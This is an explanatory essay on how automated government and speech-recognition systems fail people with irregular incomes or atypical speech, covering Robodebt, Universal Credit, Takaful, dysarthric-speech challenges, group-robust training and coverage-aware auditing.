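Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to Mortgage Business, and tried to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. It went wrong because a person's entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight, but the scheme took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year, a method called income averaging.

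Suppose a seasonal worker earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, when she claims no benefit. She earns nothing in the other 13 and correctly receives $600 in each. Her annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation invents $1,000 of income in every fortnight she was on benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200, her supposed debt is

*13 × 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $5,200*

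although she owes nothing. For someone who earned $1,000 in every fortnight, averaging would produce no error at all.

The method was therefore likely to fail people whose income varied. An expert who wrote a report for the official inquiry said in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumed stable earnings throughout the year, which is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. Stable earnings are especially unlikely for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. A student who finishes a course in November and then starts a full-time job earns unevenly across the tax year, much like the seasonal worker.

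Averaging doesn't always count against people with irregular pay. Under the same benefit rules, someone who claims all year and alternates between earning nothing and $400 a fortnight should lose $100 in benefits every second fortnight. Their average income is $200 a fortnight, so averaging would show no reduction. The false debts come mainly from large swings in income, particularly when people move on and off benefits.

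In Tucker's terms, part of each person's *X* was missing, because the tax records did not show when in the year they earned the money. Tucker describes people being excluded, but Robodebt harmed people in the opposite way, by filling the gap with a guess and sending them a bill. A system that abstained would have left the seasonal worker alone. To disprove the debt, someone might have needed payslips from five years earlier.

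Before Robodebt, officials used income averages more carefully. They did so "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient", and alongside other information, according to the inquiry's report as quoted by LSJ, a legal magazine. The government intended to apply the new measure to more than 850,000 cases. The scheme began as a budget measure, and checking each person's fortnightly pay would have cost far more than dividing annual income by 26, so cost explains the choice of method better than any technical obstacle does.

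The inquiry, a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, heard 115 witnesses and obtained over 958,000 government documents. In the report's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". The commission found that the scheme's use of averaging was inconsistent with social security law. It also heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal, according to The New Daily (2023). It concluded that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

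Mortgage Business reports that the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily reports that it wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. The first figure is the amount the government demanded and the second is the amount it collected, which probably explains most of the difference. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement with the victims in 2020.

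These figures don't measure how often averaging gave the wrong answer. Some of the people may have owed money, even though the government had no lawful basis for its calculation. To estimate the error rate, someone would have to compare a random sample of the debts with people's actual fortnightly pay.

Two of the 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) deal directly with automated decisions. The commission wanted a consistent legal framework that would let people seek a review and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. It also suggested that a public body audit automated decisions for fairness and ease of use. Publishing Robodebt's rule early could have helped a great deal, because anyone can find its flaw with simple arithmetic.

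### Two wages in one month

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, whether or not they have a job. A computer recalculates each award monthly, using the wages that employers report to the tax authority. Each "assessment period" begins on the same day of the month as the person's original claim.

Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady with a young daughter, claimed Universal Credit on 31 August 2017, so her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-to-last day of the next. Her employer paid her £472 on the last working day of each month. When a month ended on a Saturday, she was paid on the Friday, which fell in the same assessment period as her previous month's wages. The computer then counted two months' wages in one period and none in the next.

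It might seem that the high award after an empty period would make up for the low one. But parents such as Johnson could earn a certain amount each period, then £192, before their benefit fell. Above this "work allowance", each pound of earnings reduced the award by 63 pence. Over two ordinary periods, her wages would reduce her benefit by

*2 × 0.63 × (£472 − £192) = £352.80*

When both wages fell into one period, the reduction over the two periods was

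*0.63 × (£944 − £192) + £0 = £473.76*

She lost £121 in each period with no wages, because she could not use the allowance. Someone with her dates had four such periods in 2018, for a total loss of £484. This is consistent with her statement that she was losing about £500 a year.

Johnson and three other single mothers took the government to court. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), three Court of Appeal judges decided that refusing to fix the problem was so irrational that it was unlawful. They thought the problem might affect 85,000 claimants.

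The government's main defence was that the system had to be automatic. It said that automation saved money and let awards respond quickly to changes in people's lives, and that the computer needed simple inputs. One official estimated that changing the system would cost at least £7.35 million, and another said many hundreds of millions. Correcting a case by hand would take staff about an hour and a half.

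Lady Justice Rose, who wrote the main judgment, agreed that automation had real advantages but did not accept that the programme was impossible to change. Weekends and bank holidays are predictable years ahead, and a computer could be programmed to notice when someone's payday fell at the end of their assessment period. The lower estimate of £7.35 million also looks small beside the harm. Spread over 85,000 people, it is about £86 each, less than Johnson lost every time two wages fell in the same assessment period.

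The four women were not hard to model, since they had steady jobs and regular monthly salaries. The tax authority even told employers to report the contractual payday when they paid early, but the system still made the women's regular incomes look irregular. Meers describes the case in *Fatally upsetting the computer* as a collision between the automated system and the realities of claimants' lives.

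People whose pay really is irregular got much less from the ruling. Rose did not find it odd that they could use the work allowance only in periods when money arrived, and she thought a narrow exception for monthly salaries would not oblige the government to help anyone else. The November 2020 rules applied the main correction only to people with regular monthly pay. Osborne writes in *UC and 'double payment' of wages* that at first staff made the changes by hand and the department relied heavily on claimants to report the problem.

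The government capped the benefits of a worker paid every four weeks because of when her wages arrived. She worked 16 hours a week at the national living wage, which should have been enough to exempt her from the cap. The High Court called this irrational, but the Court of Appeal overturned that decision in 2021, as Hall explains in *UC*.

The minister Stephen Timms said in a parliamentary answer that the computer can now correct most cases in which two monthly wages fall into one period (Timms (2026), in *Universal Credit*). Staff have to correct the rest by hand. These usually involve pay that follows no standard pattern, which Timms described as "harder for automated systems to assess accurately". The court case therefore led to an automatic remedy for people with predictable pay, while those with less predictable pay still depend on someone noticing the mistake.

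The second group is large. *A better fit*, a briefing from Citizens Advice, a charity that advises people on benefits and debt, estimates that one in seven British employees has variable earnings and that more than a fifth of the lowest-paid workers are paid weekly. Four times a year, people paid weekly receive five pay packets in an assessment period instead of four. In the charity's example, a parent can earn £411 a month before losing 55 pence of benefit for each extra pound. A parent who earns £410 in each of two months keeps the full benefit, but one who earns £610 and then £210 loses £109, although both earn £820 in total.

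Averaging income over several months would reduce this loss. But it would also delay help for someone whose pay had just collapsed, and monthly assessment is meant to provide that help quickly. A fair version, unlike Robodebt, could let people choose between the two methods or correct the estimate later. According to *Universal Credit* (Timms, 2025), the government has considered fluctuating and four-weekly pay in its review of the benefit.

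### Changing jobs to suit a computer

The witness statements in the Johnson case show how people rearranged their lives around the assessment period. Claire Woods hesitated to accept a promotion because being paid the higher wage twice in one period would have reduced her benefit to zero. She wanted to become an occupational therapist, which required experience in the National Health Service, but it also paid on the last working day of the month. Instead, she worked in a café and as a secretary at a livestock auction, which agreed to pay her in the first week of the month.

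Woods had already closed her claim and opened a new one to get different dates, but under the rules the new claim had the same dates as the old one. Katie Stewart, another of the four, began asking employers about their payday before she applied for jobs. She and Erin Barrett had each asked their employer for a different payday, without success. Barrett fell about £1,800 behind with her rent, relied on a food bank and told the court that she had attempted suicide twice.

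Payroll data could show that Woods changed jobs, but not that she did it because of the system's calendar. The data might even make the system look successful, since her awards became steadier. Any evaluation that uses only a system's own records has this weakness, because when people do extra work to make themselves predictable, the system's errors decrease and the extra work goes unrecorded.

Lawyers look for clear examples when choosing claimants for a test case, so the four claimants are not a typical sample. A University of Bath study followed 37 households for a year and found that 20 had at least one monthly rise or fall of £400 or more in their Universal Credit. For ten households, the largest change was at least £600. Big swings therefore also happened outside the court case, but 37 households are too few for a reliable national estimate.

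Citizens Advice has many more cases, but they can't be used to calculate a rate either. In 2024–25 it helped over 2,100 people with problems about fluctuating hours and a similar number with problems about non-monthly wages. These totals leave out people who never asked for help and people whose irregular pay caused them no trouble. The cases are more useful for showing how one problem leads to another. One client with three children got £105 less benefit in months with four weekly pay packets than in months with five, because the lower earnings triggered the benefit cap.

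### Changing one's voice, or giving up

*From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 61 people who stutter. They wanted to use speech recognition, but it frequently misunderstood them or cut them off before they had finished. A voice assistant has to detect when the speaker has finished, and it can easily treat a block in someone's speech as the end of a request. A test on complete recordings would miss this problem, because the recogniser receives the whole sentence however long the speaker pauses.

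The survey helped to identify a problem that engineers could then largely fix. Lea and colleagues collected voice commands and dictation from 91 people who stutter, and used them to find changes that made the system cut people off 79 per cent less often.

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) asked 30 African Americans to keep diaries about their experiences with voice technology, in a study called *"I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive."* Participants described changing how they spoke so the devices would understand them. Errors made them think about their race and where they came from, and left them feeling that the technology was not made for people like them. An error rate counts every misheard word equally, but a misheard word may be much more discouraging to someone who takes it as a sign that they don't belong.

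This adaptation can also hide a speech recogniser's faults from its developers. Suppose a woman makes a request three times in her ordinary accent without success, then succeeds in a more standard one. A developer who reads the log carefully may notice the three failures. But if the woman uses the standard accent from then on, the log will contain only successes after that point.

Someone who gives up on the system disappears from its log, as in the model by Hashimoto and colleagues. Interviewers can find the people who left and ask them why. They may have left because of the errors, or because they never liked talking to an automated phone system.

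Surveys and diaries are usually poor at measuring how common such experiences are, because people with a grievance may be more willing to take part. If 10 per cent of people who stutter have serious trouble with voice assistants, and they are five times as likely as the others to answer a survey about it, they will make up 36 per cent of the replies. A larger survey with the same bias would give the same wrong answer more precisely. A random sample that includes people who don't use the technology would be much better, though it would cost more to recruit.

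### Jordan's cash transfers

Takaful, a programme supported by the World Bank, gives cash to poor families in Jordan. An algorithm ranks applicants from poorest to least poor using 57 indicators of their circumstances. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) draws on 70 interviews over two years and argues that the ranking probably excludes families who need help.

The indicators include how much water and electricity a family uses. Both are easy to record and usually rise with income, but a poor family may use a lot of electricity because its appliances are old or its home is badly insulated. Some applicants also believed they had lost out because they owned a car, even an old one they needed to get to work. They could not check this because neither the government nor the World Bank had published the full list of indicators and their weights.

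One source of exclusion can be identified without guessing the weights. Household size affects the ranking, and only Jordanian citizens count. Jordanian women, unlike Jordanian men, cannot pass their citizenship to a foreign spouse. A woman with a foreign husband therefore has a household that looks smaller than it is, which makes her less likely to get help. Her family is easy enough to record, and a better prediction would not help unless the government changed whom it counted.

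The World Bank's general case for this kind of targeting is that a limited budget does more good if it goes to the poorest people. Paying everyone the same amount would avoid ranking errors, but each payment would be much smaller. Every method of targeting rejects some poor families, as the results from Togo showed, so finding families that an algorithm wrongly rejected doesn't settle the argument. To find out whether Takaful does better or worse than other methods, researchers would need to visit a random sample of Jordanian households, including some that never applied, and compare their living standards with the algorithm's rankings.

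## Trials of training remedies: more data, personal models and different objectives

If a system serves a group poorly because it was trained on too few examples from that group, training it on more should reduce the errors. Since 2025, public competitions have tested this on recordings of thousands of people whose speech is hard to recognise.

### Adding recordings

The Speech Accessibility Project, based at the University of Illinois, records people whose conditions affect their speech and shares the transcribed recordings with researchers. Its first challenge, in 2025, used about 415 hours of recordings from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome, cerebral palsy, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) or a stroke. The training set contained 290 hours from 369 of them. The organisers tested the entries on recordings of other people, using only sentences that were not in the training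 set.

Twelve of the 22 teams beat the best general model the organisers had tried, which got 17.82 per cent of words wrong. The winners, from Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan, got 8.11 per cent wrong. They also raised the score for preserving the speaker's meaning from 75.85 to 88.44 per cent, according to Zheng and colleagues.

The winning method, described in *Fine-tuning Parakeet-TDT for Dysarthric Speech Recognition in the Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Takahashi, Hojo and colleagues, 2025), was fairly simple. The team started from a general recogniser that was already very accurate, whereas many researchers start from models trained on unlabelled sound. They then fine-tuned it, or continued its training, on the new recordings. To prepare the data, they cut long recordings into sentences by working out when the speaker said each word. Finally, they averaged the internal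 numbers of several saved versions of the model. Averaging can cancel some of the errors peculiar to one version, and it produces a single model that needs no more computation to run.

The fall from 17.82 to 8.11 per cent overstates what the recordings achieved, because the winners also started from a different general model. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) tested one general model before and after tuning it on a later, larger release of the data. For 41 new speakers, tuning cut the character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, from 12.16 to 6.09 per cent. New recordings can therefore halve the errors, so a shortage of recordings was a large part of the problem.

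More data can also make a recogniser less accurate if the transcripts are wrong. The page for dys-asr's *parakeet-ctc-0.6b-sapc2*, another tuned recogniser, says the transcripts used in the first attempt contained interview questions that speakers had seen on a screen but not read aloud. The affected recordings made up 31 per cent of the total time. The model learned to write out questions that nobody had spoken, and it got 32.08 per cent of words wrong in an official test, compared with 17.45 per cent for the model before tuning. The developer then removed the questions and the longest recordings. On a different set of speakers, the new version got 11.51 per cent of words wrong, compared with 24.62 per cent for the untuned model.

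### Who is missing from the new recordings

At first, and for most of the recording period, the project recruited only people with Parkinson's disease. They supplied 73.4 per cent of the training speech and 75.9 per cent of the test speech in the first challenge, so a team could win mainly by serving them well. The final test had too few people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or a stroke for Zheng and colleagues to analyse those groups separately.

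Mild cases also dominate the severity ratings. Speech-language pathologists rated some recordings from 1 to 7 for how hard they were to understand. *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (Jia, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes these ratings as "heavily biased toward level 1", the mildest. Fewer than one in 25 training recordings had such a rating. A later release had 959 speakers, but the rated recordings used in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) included nobody who had had a stroke. A project meant to help people who are hard to model can therefore collect the most data on those who are easiest to recruit and record.

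A group with less training data could still benefit more. In the first challenge, the general model got 17.09 per cent of words wrong for people with Parkinson's disease and 16.88 per cent for people with ALS. The five best entries averaged 10.06 per cent for Parkinson's disease and 7.36 per cent for ALS, although far more of the training speech came from people with Parkinson's disease. Zheng and colleagues suggest this was because the ALS speakers in the test varied less from one another.

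The project's second challenge, in 2026, used a more balanced set of speakers. The table shows how many people with each condition were in its training set, and the average word error rate for new speakers after dys-asr tuned a model on that set.

| Condition | Training speakers | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 311 | 7.5% |
| ALS | 167 | 9.4% |
| Stroke | 85 | 14.8% |
| Cerebral palsy | 167 | 20.4% |
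| Down syndrome | 145 | 21.6% |

The number of speakers explains only part of this. The training data included 167 speakers with ALS and 167 with cerebral palsy, yet the error rate was more than twice as high for cerebral palsy. Individual error rates ranged from 1.24 to 71.5 per cent, and 12 of the 124 test speakers had rates above 30 per cent.

Nguyen and colleagues grouped the same 124 people by how many errors Whisper made on their speech. Tuning a different model cut its character error rate on new sentences from 51.9 to 30.6 per cent for the hardest group, a 41 per cent reduction, and from 2.4 to 1.9 per cent for the easiest, a 20 per cent reduction. The hardest group's error rate fell from 22 times the easiest group's to 16 times, so the gap narrowed in both absolute and relative terms. But nearly a third of the hardest group's characters were still wrong, and nobody tested whether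 such transcripts are useful.

Testing a tuned model on sentences from its training set can make it look better than it is. For new speakers, the tuned model's character error rate was 2.58 per cent on sentences that other people had read in the training set and 6.42 per cent on new ones. The untuned model did worse on the known sentences than on the new ones, so the known sentences were not easier. They did tend to be shorter, but the tuned model still made about 1.7 times as many errors on new sentences of similar length.

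When the same person had said the same sentence in training, the character error rate was only 0.75 per cent. That accuracy could be useful to someone who mostly needs a few fixed commands. A man with dysarthria might record "call my sister" a few times and have his phone recognise that request reliably, even if it still transcribes his dictation poorly.

### A second challenge, with a prize for speed

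The second challenge, one of 16 competitions accepted by the 2026 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, has a separate track for live transcription, because an accurate transcript that arrives ten seconds late is little help in a conversation. The organisers take the median delay before the first word appears and the median delay between the end of the recording and the final text, then average the two.

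Every team with a system on the "Pareto frontier" gets an equal share of a $10,000 prize. A system is on the frontier if no rival is both faster and more accurate. The rules treat offline systems as infinitely slow, so only the most accurate offline system can win a share.

Early results suggest that live systems can be fast with little loss of accuracy. On the first of two hidden test sets, the best offline entry from Nguyen and colleagues had a character error rate of 7.81 per cent, compared with 15.26 per cent for the official baseline. Their fastest live entry had an error rate of 8.07 per cent and an average delay of 0.43 seconds on ordinary processors without a graphics card. Another live entry had an error rate of 7.96 per cent and a delay of about 0.47 seconds. Their first live attempt had taken more than seven seconds to show a stable first word. The prizes depend on the second test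 set, and the organisers had not released its results when Nguyen and colleagues wrote in November 2026.

Because the prize rule uses average errors and median delays, a team could win with a system that is hopeless for the slowest speakers. Nguyen and colleagues found that several changes to their system made no difference to the overall score but made it worse for people with slow or severely affected speech.

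### Children's speech

Transcribed recordings of children's speech are rare. In 2026 the company DrivenData ran a challenge with about 515 hours of them, called On Top of Pasketti after a young child's pronunciation of "spaghetti". More than 800 people took part. Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz report in *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti* that the winning entry got 19.4 per cent of words wrong, less than half the error rate of either Whisper or a version of Whisper that researchers had already tuned on children's speech.

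The best entries trained for one or two days, at an estimated computing cost of $50 to $250. Preparing the data took much longer. DrivenData's transcribers worked on 253 hours of speech between May 2025 and July 2026. A few hundred dollars of computing can halve a group's errors, so the developers of general recognisers can hardly blame the technology for those errors. The cost of transcription and the privacy of children's recordings are more reasonable explanations, and some recordings were too sensitive to share with the contestants.

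The youngest children again benefited least. DrivenData retrained the winning approach on 372 hours of speech from more than 3,600 children. Its *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* reports that the retrained model got 31 per cent of words wrong at ages 3 and 4, 11 per cent at ages 5 to 7, and 10 per cent at ages 8 to 11. The winning contestant's final model also did worse on noisy classroom recordings, getting 48 per cent of words wrong, compared with 19 per cent on the public test.

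Flasterstein and colleagues argue that a transcript can be useful even with 20 or 30 per cent of its words wrong. This is plausible for a reading test, where the software is given the words the child is supposed to say, but less so for a four-year-old whose "firetruck" is transcribed as "why do not you wear", one of the worst results in the challenge.

### One speaker or many

A developer can tune a speech recogniser to one person's voice instead of a whole group's. Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*, using a small version of Whisper and the eight dysarthric speakers in the TORGO collection. They tested each model on prompts that were not in its training data. The table gives word error rates for all eight speakers and for the two with the highest and lowest rates before tuning.

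| Training after the general model | Average | Hardest speaker | Easiest speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 149.3% | 7.1% |
| Other dysarthric speakers | 49.3% | 83.8% | 9.8% |
| The speaker's own recordings | 36.5% | 59.2% | 6.6% |
| Others, then own (average version) | 36.5% | 57.1% | 9.1% |
| Others, then own (best version) | 32.6% | 50.7% | 6.6% |

Recordings of other people helped a lot, and the speaker's own recordings helped more. Raja and colleagues conclude that it is best to use both. For each speaker, they built seven group models, tuned each one to that speaker, and reported the one with the lowest error rate. Their conclusion depends on that selection, because on average these models were no better than a model tuned only on the speaker's own recordings.

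Group training has a clearer advantage when the user can record only a little. Personal models trained from a group model had an error rate of 36.4 per cent with 128 recordings per person, while those trained from the general model had an error rate of 37 per cent with up to 256. For someone who finds speaking tiring, making half as many recordings matters more than a point or two of accuracy.

Personal models transferred poorly between people with severe dysarthria. In one set of tests, a model tuned to the speaker who was hardest to recognise got 56 per cent of his words wrong, while models tuned to the other seven people got 75 to 91 per cent wrong. But the speaker who was easiest to recognise had error rates of 8 to 17 per cent whichever model he used.

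Tuning the encoder, the part of the model that turns sound into a numerical description, helped most. Tuning it alone on other dysarthric speakers gave an average error rate of 49.3 per cent, compared with 58.2 per cent for tuning the whole model and 64.4 per cent for tuning only the decoder, which turns that description into words. This makes sense because dysarthria does not affect a person's command of language.

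With only eight speakers and 132 minutes of recordings, the study cannot establish how well personal models work in general. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) describes a later, more encouraging case. Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, tuned Whisper on a few hundred recordings of himself, totalling a few hours. On 100 new utterances, the large version's word error rate fell from 30 to 12 per cent, and the medium version's from 49 to 17 per cent. Condado then built a phone app that repeats his words in a synthetic voice. All the processing happens on his own equipment, so he doesn't have to give a company his recordings.

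Condado used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the general model unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers, so a personal version cannot make the recogniser worse for anyone else. But the user needs suitable hardware, a couple of days of computing and the stamina to record. Condado is also a programmer, which most people with dysarthria are not. If a degenerative condition changes the user's voice, they may have to record again.

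Some methods require less effort from the user. In *Personalized Fine-Tuning with Controllable Synthetic Speech from LLM-Generated Transcripts*, Wagner, Baumann and colleagues (2025) gave a shared model a short numerical summary of each speaker's voice, which consistently reduced errors. They also trained it on artificial dysarthric speech, which cut the remaining errors by up to about 7 per cent. A cut of that size would lower the share of wrong words from 10 per cent to about 9.3 per cent, so artificial speech is a modest supplement to real recordings.

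Tuning a shared model on a group carries more risk for typical speakers. In the study by Raja and colleagues, the error rate for the easiest speaker to recognise rose from 7.1 per cent with the general model to 9.8 per cent with the group model. Neither accessibility challenge scored entries on typical speech, so their results do not show how much accuracy other users might lose. A company could avoid the problem by offering the tuned model as a setting, provided the people who need it can find it.

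### Training for the worst-served group

Developers can also change what training minimises. Suppose one version of a recogniser has an error rate of 4 per cent for 95 per cent of users and 50 per cent for the rest, while another has rates of 6 and 35 per cent. Ordinary training favours the first version because its average error is lower (6.3 per cent against 7.45), whereas training that minimises the worst-group error favours the second.

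The general method is called distributionally robust optimisation. It chooses the model's internal numbers, *θ*, to achieve

*minimum over θ of [maximum over Q in S of E_Q(loss)]*

where the loss is the measure of error used in training, *Q* is a possible mix of cases, *S* is the set of mixes the developer wants to guard against, and *E_Q* is the average over one mix. In the group version, *S* contains every possible mix of some named groups. The worst possible mix then consists entirely of the worst-served group, so the formula becomes

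*minimum over θ of [maximum over groups g of the average loss in g]*

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed a practical method for training large models this way. After each small batch of examples, the program multiplies each group's weight by *e*^(*η* × loss), where *η* sets the speed of adjustment, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. It then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. For example, if two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.2 and 1.0, and *η* is 0.1, the second group has 83 per cent of the weight after 20 batches.

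Sagawa and colleagues tried a training method that favours the worst-served group, but at first it barely helped on two of their three datasets. A large model can memorise its training examples, including those from the smallest group, so every group's training loss falls almost to zero and there is no worst-served group left to favour. The model still fails on new members of the small group. The method worked once they prevented memorisation, either by stopping training early or by penalising large weights in the model.

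The table compares ordinary training with the group method and early stopping. The tasks were telling water birds from land birds, telling whether people in photographs had blond hair, and deciding how two sentences relate.

| Task | Ordinary: average accuracy | Ordinary: worst group | Group method: average accuracy | Group method: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
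| Hair colour | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Accuracy for the worst-served group rose by 12 to 47 percentage points, while average accuracy fell by 1 to 4. The method can therefore add more errors than it removes. Blond men, the smallest group in the hair-colour task, made up less than 1 per cent of the training photographs. If they were also the worst-served group, then among 10,000 similar photographs the method would correctly classify at least 40 more of the 85 or so blond men, but about 340 fewer of everybody else. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. In the bird task, penalising large model weights instead of stopping training early helped the worst-served group almost as much, bringing its accuracy to 84.6 per cent, and lowered average accuracy by less than one point.

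### Why simple rebalancing often does as well

A much cruder method is to discard examples from the larger groups until every group is the same size. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, using the same three tasks and a fourth, detecting toxic comments. Averaged over the four, accuracy for the worst group was 73.5 per cent with ordinary training, 78.8 per cent with discarding and 80.5 per cent with the group method. Training on the reduced data was about seven times faster.

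In the bird data, the smallest of the four groups had 56 photographs, so balancing the groups left 224 of the original 4,795. A model trained on this 5 per cent got 89.1 per cent right in the worst group, slightly more than the group method's 87.1 per cent. In the full set, most water birds appeared against water and most land birds against land, so a model could use the background to predict the type of bird. Making the groups equal in size removed that correlation.

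The model could manage with so few photographs because it had already learned to recognise objects from a much larger collection. Similarly, when a team tunes a general speech recogniser only on recordings of people with speech disabilities, the recogniser has already learned from hundreds of thousands of hours of ordinary speech. Leaving ordinary speech out of the last stage stops it from outweighing the few hundred hours of unusual speech.

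The group method was clearly better for sentence pairs, reaching 78 per cent accuracy in the worst group, compared with 69.6 per cent for the best balancing method. Idrissi and colleagues suggest this is because the misleading cue, a word such as "never", helps with only a small proportion of examples. Balancing is also unlikely to help much where a group sounds different but has no misleading cue.

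They also found that knowing who belongs to which group matters more for choosing a model than for training one. When they picked the version with the best average accuracy instead of the best worst-group accuracy, the worst group's accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A developer who uses the group method but picks the final version by average accuracy could lose most of the benefit.

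All these methods are harder to use when nobody knows who is in which group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that the group method needs a label for every training and validation example, and that such labels are often missing. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) showed that wrong labels also weaken balancing, whether it discards examples or changes their weights. One fallback is to balance the data across possible answers instead of groups, which *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) describes as surprisingly powerful. In speech recognition, a group label may be a medical diagnosis, which some users have good reason to keep private.

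Recent work mostly tries to make the group method steadier. On small datasets, nearly all the weight can end up on one hard group, according to *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), a study of lung scans in which one group had only five training examples. Its remedy is a penalty for weights that are far from equal. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to speech models, choosing the weights *z* to achieve

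*maximum over z of [sum of z_g × loss_g − λ × D(z, equal weights)]*

where *D* measures the distance between two sets of weights and *λ* is the strength of the penalty. The best weights are proportional to *e*^(loss ÷ *λ*). With losses of 0.2 and 1.0, the worse-served group gets 88 per cent of the weight if *λ* is 0.4 but only 55 per cent if *λ* is 4, so a developer can choose a compromise between the average and the worst group.

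*STaR-DRO* (2026) found that whether the method is worth using can depend on how steady its weights are. On a task of assigning codes to text, the standard group method reduced the average loss across groups but lowered the two main accuracy scores by 2.1 and 1.4 points. A version with steadier weights raised both scores by 1.1 points.

### Errors that no training method removes

None of these remedies can remove noise. If someone's condition makes "sip" and "ship" sound exactly alike, the recogniser needs other information, such as the rest of the conversation or a video of the speaker's lips.

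Noise can also make worst-group training wasteful. Suppose one group's error rate cannot go below 30 per cent, while another's could fall from 10 to 4 per cent. The worst-group error is 30 per cent either way, so helping the second group does not improve the training objective. The program keeps putting extra weight on the first group, although this cannot lower its error any further. A developer could subtract each group's unavoidable error first, but would need a reliable estimate of it.

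Severely dysarthric speech is probably less noisy than the error rates suggest. Fernando Lobo, Condado's colleague for many years, could not understand him when they first met but now understands him almost perfectly. The information must therefore be present when Condado speaks, although a listener in the room can also see his face and knows what he is likely to talk about. Better models or more of his recordings may eliminate most of the remaining errors.

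Changes to training are less likely to help a casual worker who applies for a loan. Reweighting hardly improved Blattner and Nelson's credit models, and a different objective can't make up for wages that nobody recorded.

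## Evaluation remedies: counting the people a system leaves out

An ordinary accuracy test may not count a casual worker whose records are missing, because if the system gives no output, there is nothing to mark right or wrong. To find out how well the system serves everyone who applies, auditors have to count the missing outputs too.

### An audit of 10,000 applicants

Suppose an auditor examines a system that decides who qualifies for a loan. Of 10,000 applicants, 9,000 have full records. The system decides on all of them, and 98 per cent of those decisions are correct. The other 1,000 have thin records. The system makes no decision on 600 of them, and 70 per cent of its decisions on the remaining 400 are correct.

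| | Full records | Thin records | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Outputs | 9,000 | 400 | 9,400 |
| Correct outputs | 8,820 | 280 | 9,100 |
| Coverage | 100% | 40% | 94% |
| Accuracy over outputs | 98% | 70% | 96.8% |
| Correct results per applicant | 98% | 28% | 91% |

The 96.8 per cent figure is useful to a loan officer deciding how far to trust an output, but 70 per cent is a better guide if the officer can see that the applicant's file is thin. A government that wants to know how often the system works for the people who use it needs the 91 per cent figure. A casual worker deciding whether to apply should look at the 28 per cent figure.

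A company could improve some of these figures without serving anyone better. If the system refused all 1,000 thin files, its accuracy over outputs would rise to 98 per cent, but correct results per applicant would fall to 88.2 per cent. If it instead guessed the 600 missing results and got 55 per cent of them right, correct results per applicant would rise to 94.3 per cent, but wrong results would rise from 300 to 570. The guesses would add 330 right results and 270 wrong ones, so guessing would be worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong result was less than about 1.2 times the benefit of a right one. Auditors should therefore report coverage beside accuracy, both overall and for each group.

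Coverage is easier to measure than accuracy. A company's logs can show when a required piece of data was missing, which Tucker calls "a measurable and auditable event". To measure accuracy, an auditor also needs the right answers, and a lender usually has those only for people it lent to.

The logs omit anyone who gave up before applying. If another 500 people with thin records gave up, only 280 of 1,500, or 19 per cent, would have got a correct result. The omitted group can be large. In rural Togo, only about 40 per cent of eligible people tried to register for the Novissi payments.

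### Severity, and who takes the test

A single figure for a disadvantaged group can mislead in the same way as a single figure for everyone. In the test by Alsayegh and Masood, AssemblyAI's word error rates were 1.7 per cent for mild dysarthria, 18.2 per cent for moderate and 51.8 per cent for severe. If a test used 60 speakers with mild dysarthria, 20 with moderate and 20 with severe, and all spoke the same amount, the average would be 15 per cent. If the numbers were 80, 10 and 10, the average would be 8.4 per cent, although the recogniser would be no better.

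The severity ratings in the Speech Accessibility Project were mostly mild, so a company that reports one error rate for "dysarthric speech" may be describing mostly people whom its product already understands.

Severity labels are also hard to compare between studies. Alsayegh and Masood point out that TORGO's labels come from the collection itself, not from a standard clinical assessment. "Severe" may therefore mean something different in another dataset. Publishing an error rate for each speaker, as they did, lets readers see the range within each category.

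### How much a small group can show

Dividing people into groups leaves few in each, which makes accuracy for each group harder to estimate. Suppose 20 of the loan applicants are seasonal farm workers, and 14 of them, or 70 per cent, get a correct result. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 85 per cent. With 280 correct results out of 400 people, also 70 per cent, the interval would run from about 65 to 74 per cent.

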